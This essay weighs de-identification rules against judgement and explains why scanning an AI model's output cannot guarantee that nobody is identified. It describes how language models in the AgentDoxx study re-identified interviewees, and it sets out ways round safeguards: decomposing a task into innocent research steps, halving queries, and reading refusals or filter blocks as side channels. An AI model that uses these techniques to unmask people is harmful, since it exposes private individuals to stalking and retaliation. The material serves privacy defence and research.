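In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with EU digital rules. The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person. This would have added part of the reasoning in the SRB case to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

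The member states did not accept this change. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. The final text could still differ, because they must reach an agreement with the European Parliament. *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments proposed there.

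### The case for lists and the case for judgement

A small hospital can apply Safe Harbor's list of identifiers without hiring a statistician, and two hospitals that apply it to the same table should get nearly the same result. HHS states that Safe Harbor was meant to be a simple method. Reviewing a million notes at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years for one full-time employee. An expert could check a sample instead, but might miss the organ builder. If every release needed a review of every note, research that could help many patients might never start.

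Judgement is less predictable, and a publisher who wants to release data may choose an expert likely to agree. Stalla-Bourdillon, who supports a contextual test, warns against reducing it to "subjective judgment calls" that ignore established statistical methods.

But a list can leave in identifying details while removing useful ones. Safe Harbor leaves in the triplets but removes the exact treatment dates that a researcher may need to study recovery. An expert can keep precise times and make locations less precise, or do the reverse, depending on the research.

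For tables with a few demographic columns, the evidence favours the list, because the known risk is small and review is expensive. The case for judgement is stronger for published notes, since the facts that identify a patient may not fit any listed type. A hospital could combine the two by removing the listed items from every note, then using a model to find unusual stories for a person to review.

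### What a PII scan proves

A scan that finds nothing has a different value under each test:

| Test | What a clean scan supports | What the publisher must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | The listed items are probably gone | The filter covered all 18 types, and the hospital has no actual knowledge that patients are identifiable |
| Expert Determination | Direct identifiers are less likely to remain | The risk from the remaining facts is very small for the expected recipient |
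| EU and UK identifiability test | The publisher has removed some unnecessary personal data | Nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person from what remains |
| EDPB test for AI models | The training data contained fewer identifiers | The risks of extraction and of disclosure in answers are insignificant |

Even for Safe Harbor, a filter's categories must match those in the law. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no category for ages over 89, and its date category may remove years a hospital is allowed to keep. The ICO states that removing direct identifiers is not enough for anonymity and that masking alone is not an anonymisation technique. It still expects publishers to remove identifiers they don't need, because the law requires them to keep personal data to a minimum.

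The tests also differ in whom they protect. HIPAA does not specifically require a hospital to remove the surgeon's name from the organ builder's note, because the surgeon is not the patient. Under the GDPR, that name is personal data about the surgeon, even if nobody could identify the patient.

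## What scanning a model's output can guarantee

Under the legal tests, a publisher has time to examine a text before releasing it. An AI assistant writes new text for every user, so the company that runs it has only moments to decide whether to release each answer, and in practice it must leave most of those decisions to software.

The simplest output scanner is a rule that takes a string of text and returns either "pass" or "block". The result depends only on the string, so the same words get the same result regardless of who asked for them or what the model has already told that person. This is also true of a scanner that masks part of an answer and returns the edited string.

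### What a measured error rate supports

A scanner can make a limited promise about the items on its list. Suppose a company runs its scanner on 3,000 answers that contain card numbers, and the scanner misses none. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the scanner misses fewer than one card number in 1,000, but only in answers that resemble the test answers. The scanner can miss far more when digits appear as words, and a user can ask the model to write them that way.

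A much stronger promise would be that no answer that passes the scanner reveals who someone is. For a rule about strings to guarantee this, four things would have to be true:

1. An answer that identifies nobody to one reader identifies nobody to any other reader.
2. The words of an answer show whether it identifies someone.
3. Answers that are safe separately are also safe together.
4. Blocking an answer reveals nothing.

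None of them is true in general.

### One answer, two readers

Suppose someone asks the school's assistant about an anonymous complaint, and it replies, "The writer used to work on trawlers." As with the teacher's forum post, this detail identifies the writer to a colleague but means little to a stranger. The scanner has to either pass the sentence for both readers or block it for both.

Ordinary facts can identify the writer too, not just unusual ones like the trawlers. A reader who has narrowed the candidates to two members of staff can pick the right one using any statement about the writer that is true of only one of them. To protect the writer from every possible reader, a scanner would therefore have to block every statement that fits some candidates and not others, which includes almost anything worth saying about the writer. Dwork's proof about statistical databases shows that even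 an average can reveal a fact about someone if the reader has the right clue.

There are trivial exceptions. A scanner identifies nobody if it blocks everything, or if it passes only fixed replies, such as the school's opening hours, and the assistant does not use anyone's personal data to choose between them. The operator could also control who reads the text instead of what it contains, as a hospital does when it lets only approved researchers see its notes.

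Scanning could be useful without protecting people from every possible reader. A company could aim to protect them only from strangers, by blocking any answer that seems to fit fewer than 1,000 people in the country. Even if the company's estimates were good, this protection would depend on an assumption about what readers know, which can't be checked by scanning the text.

### When a name is an identification

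Finding a name in a model's output isn't enough to tell whether the reply exposes someone, because that also depends on the question. Suppose the chemistry teacher is called Tom Marsh. If a parent asks who teaches chemistry, the model can harmlessly reply "Tom Marsh", since his name is on the school's website. But the same reply to a manager who asks who wrote the complaint reveals that he did.

Blocking every personal name would stop the assistant from discussing history, football or the news. Allowing only the names of public figures would still let it identify those who write anonymously. Claude recognised Kelsey Piper, a well-known journalist, from 125 words.

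An answer can also identify someone without containing a name. "Yes" is enough if the question was whether the chemistry teacher wrote the complaint. In the InferLink tests, models compared two tables and could identify customers by saying which anonymous row belonged to each. A user can also ask for the title of the person's latest book or the name spelled backwards. To recognise these answers as identifications, a scanner needs at least the question, which the simple string rule does not examine.

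### Answers that add up

Even a scanner that blocked every reply except "yes" or "no" could not keep the teacher's identity secret. The school has 60 staff, and each reply can halve the list of candidates. A manager could ask whether the teacher's surname is in the first half of the alphabetical list, then keep asking the same question about the names that remain. Six replies are enough, because they can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 people.

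Questions about large groups are no safer, because two counts can differ by one person, as the school's counselling figures did in March and April. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call comparing such counts a differencing attack. Without waiting for anyone to leave, an attacker can learn whether X has the sickle cell trait by asking how many people in a medical database have it and then how many people not named X have it.

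*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language model safety in general and argues that filtering direct answers does not stop an attacker from piecing together sensitive information.

Database researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticized existing access controls for keeping no history of the information they had already given out. The natural remedy is query auditing, in which software checks each new question against all earlier answers and blocks the new answer if combining it with them would reveal a protected fact.

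This check is harder than it sounds. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example that works as follows when the secret is whether each of four patients has an illness:

- Exactly one of Ada, Ben and Cleo has it.
- Exactly one of Cleo and Dan has it.
- Exactly one of Ben and Dan has it.

If Dan were healthy, Ben and Cleo would both have to be ill, which contradicts the count for Ada, Ben and Cleo. So Dan is ill, Ben and Cleo are healthy, and Ada must be ill too. Anyone who has the three counts can work out everyone's condition, even though no count is about a single person.

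For four patients, an auditor can try all 16 combinations of ill and healthy, but each additional patient doubles that number. According to *QuerySnout* (2022), auditing such counts is co-NP-hard, even when the auditor can examine all the questions together before answering any. No known method is therefore sure to stay fast as the database grows. Dwork and Roth add that if users can ask sufficiently complex questions, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two questions form a differencing attack.

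These results concern the hardest cases, and many everyday questions are easy to check. An auditor can also refuse whenever it is unsure. But people ask chatbots questions in ordinary language about facts that aren't organized in a table, so a chatbot's auditor would often be unsure.

### Refusals that give the answer away

Suppose three employees received bonuses that add up to 15,000 dollars. A colleague learns the total, then asks for the largest bonus, and the auditor refuses. The answer would reveal somebody's bonus only if all three were 5,000 dollars. If the bonuses were unequal, the largest figure would not show who had received it, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The colleague can therefore work out all three bonuses from the refusal. Shmatikov credits this example to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim.

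In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to answer a question without looking at the answer. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the person asking already has. That person could run the same calculation and predict a refusal, so they learn nothing new from it.

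In the bonus example, a simulatable auditor would refuse to state the largest bonus whatever the real figures were, because three equal bonuses are possible once the total is known. If the bonuses were 2,000, 4,000 and 9,000 dollars, it would withhold a harmless answer from the colleague. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) warns that ordinary auditors may also reject many queries when a database holds a lot of sensitive data and users have background knowledge.

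An AI company would make the bonus auditor's mistake if it blocked guesses about someone's identity only when they were right. A manager could ask about each of the 60 staff in turn and get 59 denials and one refusal, which would identify the person. If the model were only guessing, the scanner would let its wrong guesses through.

Some existing products filter a model's output to stop it from repeating its training data word for word. When such a filter blocks a passage, the block reveals that the passage is in the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack that used this leak to find the exact cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

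A chatbot should decide whether to refuse based on the request alone. If it declines every request to name the writer of an anonymous text before looking for the writer, the refusal does not show whether the writer can be found.

### How often the safeguards work

A safeguard may stop most attacks even if it can't guarantee anything. Wen and Li tested several safeguards on AgentDoxx, a set of invented interviews they built after finding 43 likely matches among Anthropic's real interviews.

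The researchers started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions and had linked to web pages about themselves. Models collected facts from those pages and wrote a simulated interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers instructed the models to describe details such as employers and publications without naming them, then removed direct identifiers that had slipped through. Human judges who saw a mixture of these interviews and Anthropic's real ones told them apart 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

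Wen and Li then asked models to name the interviewees, in 15 configurations that differed in the model, how much it reasoned and whether it could search the web. They removed search results from the original forum. The five best configurations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people correctly. The scoring was somewhat generous, because an answer counted as correct if any name in it was right. But an attacker could get more reliable results by ignoring doubtful names. For six of the configurations, names given with high confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time.

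With web search turned off, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%.

All these people had publicised themselves online, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders, so the percentages do not describe the general public. The risk also varied widely by profession. Averaged over the configurations, confident answers named 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's research is distinctive and easy to look up, whereas many actors share a film's credits.

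Wen and Li compared defences on 143 of the interviews, using 12 of the configurations. At least one configuration had already identified each of these interviewees, which is why average accuracy without any defence was as high as 75.1%.

| Defence | Average accuracy | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
| Masking named entities with Presidio | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 1.50% |
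| Redacting passages that a trained model picked out | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |
| Telling the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% | 0% |

For 85.3% of the interviews, at least one configuration still named the right person after entity masking. This figure matters most to an interviewee because an attacker can try several models.

The targeted redaction came from a small model that Wen and Li trained on records of earlier attacks to recognize which passages had identified people. It removed about six times as much text as Presidio, which explains part of its advantage. Inserting false details worked about as well with fewer changes, and it defeated every configuration on 44 of the 143 interviews. However, the software that inserted them had a list of true facts about each person, and the interviews no longer described the people accurately.

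Masking, paraphrasing, redaction and false details all change the interview before the attacking model reads it. The privacy instruction is the closest of these defences to output scanning, because only it controls what the model does with the text it receives.

### Withholding the name

The instruction told models not to identify anyone or do anything that could help others identify them. Its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro named none of the interviewees correctly, down from 95% or more without the instruction. Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more of them than it had without the instruction.

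Across all configurations, 989 of the 1,716 answers named nobody. Of these, 58% still described the person, with details such as occupation, employer and research area. One answer omitted the name but described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, gave two institutions and mentioned an unusual type of lectureship. A scanner for personal names would pass this answer, but a reader could paste it into a search engine to try to identify the person.

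Wen and Li did not test how many of the descriptions would lead a reader to the right person. Some probably only repeated facts from the interview, so an attacker who has the interview would learn nothing new from them. A description is more dangerous when it adds facts from the web, or when it reaches someone who hasn't read the interview.

In 37% of the answers that named nobody, the person's name had still appeared in the model's search results. In one case, the model ran eight searches, two of them for the person's real name, and then returned an empty list. This does no direct harm if the user sees only the final answer. But some products also show the searches and the pages behind an answer, and the provider may keep a record of them. A scanner that reads only the answer would miss the name in either place.

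The two models that named nobody correctly would look equally safe on accuracy alone, but they behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the interviewee's name in 62% of cases and described the evidence in nearly every answer that withheld a name. GPT-5.6 Terra retrieved the name in 18% of cases and usually returned nothing.

### Scanners that see the whole conversation

The best reply to the argument against scanners is to give them more context. A scanner that has the question, the earlier answers and the search record can catch disclosures that a rule applied to a single string cannot.

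Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes a tool that keeps a running score for a conversation. Each type of personal detail has a weight *w*, such as 0.60 for a name or salary, 0.50 for a location and 0.30 for an employer. The weight counts for more as other types appear beside it:

score = Σ *w* × (1 + α × number of other types seen so far)

With α = 0.1, a user who gives only a name scores 0.60. Adding a city raises the score to 1.21, an employer to 1.68 and a salary to 2.60. When the score reaches a threshold, which Panjwani set between 1.5 and 2.5, the tool replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones before sending it to the model.

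This catches a gradual build-up that a message-by-message filter would treat as a series of separate details. But the tool relies on Presidio and some extra patterns to find the details, so the trawlers and the twins would add nothing to the score. The weights also depend on the type of detail, not its rarity, so a city of ten million counts as much as a village of 300. Panjwani tested the tool on four invented conversations and designed it to protect users from the model's provider. A company could run a similar score on the model's answers, but it would have the same limitations.

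The tool's memory lasts for one conversation, while many assistants remember users for months. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single conversation reveals that the user is going to counselling there on that date, but if the user later asks for a packing list, the assistant might mention the counselling.

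The researchers invented 288 cases of this kind and tested six memory systems with a small model told not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. Depending on the memory system, the model repeatedly stated the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When it had the full text of every past conversation, it did so in 22.9%.

A scanner that searched the stored memories for sensitive values would not predict these disclosures well, because they depended on how the facts connected, which a list of values does not show. With one memory system, the model had the service, the place and the date every time but put them together in only about one answer in seven. In a further test on some of the cases, Yang and colleagues removed the clues that connected the conversations but left the sensitive values in place, and this could change whether the model stated the secret.

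Scanning is easier when the scanner is given the purpose of an answer. A packing list needs the length of the trip and perhaps the weather, so the scanner can remove anything about counselling without tracing how the assistant got it. The company could then guarantee, within an error rate it can measure, that answers contain only what the task permits. But somebody has to decide what each task permits, which is much harder for open-ended questions about people than for packing lists.

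The search record may be the most useful addition. In AgentDoxx, when a model searched for the right person's name, it then gave that name more than 99% of the time. About seven in eight of Kimi K3's correct identifications involved such a search. A monitor could therefore stop a model that starts searching for a private person whom the user has not mentioned, but this would also interrupt harmless work, such as finding out who wrote an article. It would also miss almost all identifications by models that reason little, such as Llama 4 Maverick, because they hardly ever searched for names.

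Even a scanner with all of this information can examine only what passes through the company's own systems. Two managers with separate accounts can compare their answers in person. To detect that they are asking about the same complaint, the company would have to store and link their conversations, which would create another collection of sensitive text.

### Refusing the request

A company can also refuse certain tasks, whatever the answer would have been. This avoids informative refusals. The AgentDoxx results for GPT-5.6 Terra suggest that a capable model can follow such a rule consistently when users state their purpose openly.

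A user trying to identify someone does not have to ask the model who the person is. Wen and Li avoided that question in one version of their attack on Anthropic's real interviews. They asked a model what kinds of public work people in the interviewee's profession produce, had it extract descriptions of such work from the interview, and then had it search for matching works. This version found 27 of the 43 likely matches. Each request looks like ordinary research, and many people make similar requests for good reasons.

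A broad refusal rule would stop more of these attacks, but it would also refuse some legitimate requests. Ko and colleagues found that one model under a privacy instruction refused legitimate parts of its work. A broad rule would also keep people from using a strong model to check whether their own post could identify them, which is one of the best ways to find out before publishing it. A company can promise, at most, to refuse requests that it recognises as attempts to identify someone.

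### Slowing attackers down

Lermen and colleagues suggest that forums limit how much user data an account can download through their programming interface, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. AI companies could watch for customers who seem to be identifying people on a large scale.

Suppose a forum has 89,000 users and lets each account read 500 profiles a day. Copying the whole forum would take one account 178 days, which would discourage a curious individual. An organisation with 100 accounts would need less than two days, unless the forum noticed that the accounts were connected. Copies that people made before the limit would also still be in circulation.

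These limits protect a population better than they protect a particular person, because a stalker with one target needs only one profile. A forum can promise to make mass identification slower and easier to notice, but it cannot promise any protection to a person being stalked.

Scanning and refusals probably help most against casual misuse. Someone annoyed by an anonymous review may paste it into a chatbot on impulse, and may give up if the chatbot declines. Getting around the refusal by splitting the task into innocent steps or setting up another model takes time and some knowledge. A safeguard can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a determined investigator, but neither Wen and Li nor Lermen and colleagues measured how many people would be put off, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

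### Models that anyone can run

All these measures depend on a company controlling the user's access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a scanner or the privacy instruction that Wen and Li tested.

Open-weight models are no longer much weaker at this task. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best configurations in AgentDoxx. Their users still need a search service, and the company that provides it could refuse suspicious queries. But Wen and Li estimate that limiting what these two models can retrieve would, on its own, prevent only about half of their correct identifications, because the models often had the name before they searched.

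A company can therefore make promises about its own service, such as how often its scanner misses a card number or how often its model names someone when a user asks directly. It cannot make the same promises about text that other people can copy, such as the teacher's public forum post, because anyone can give that text to a model that has no scanner.
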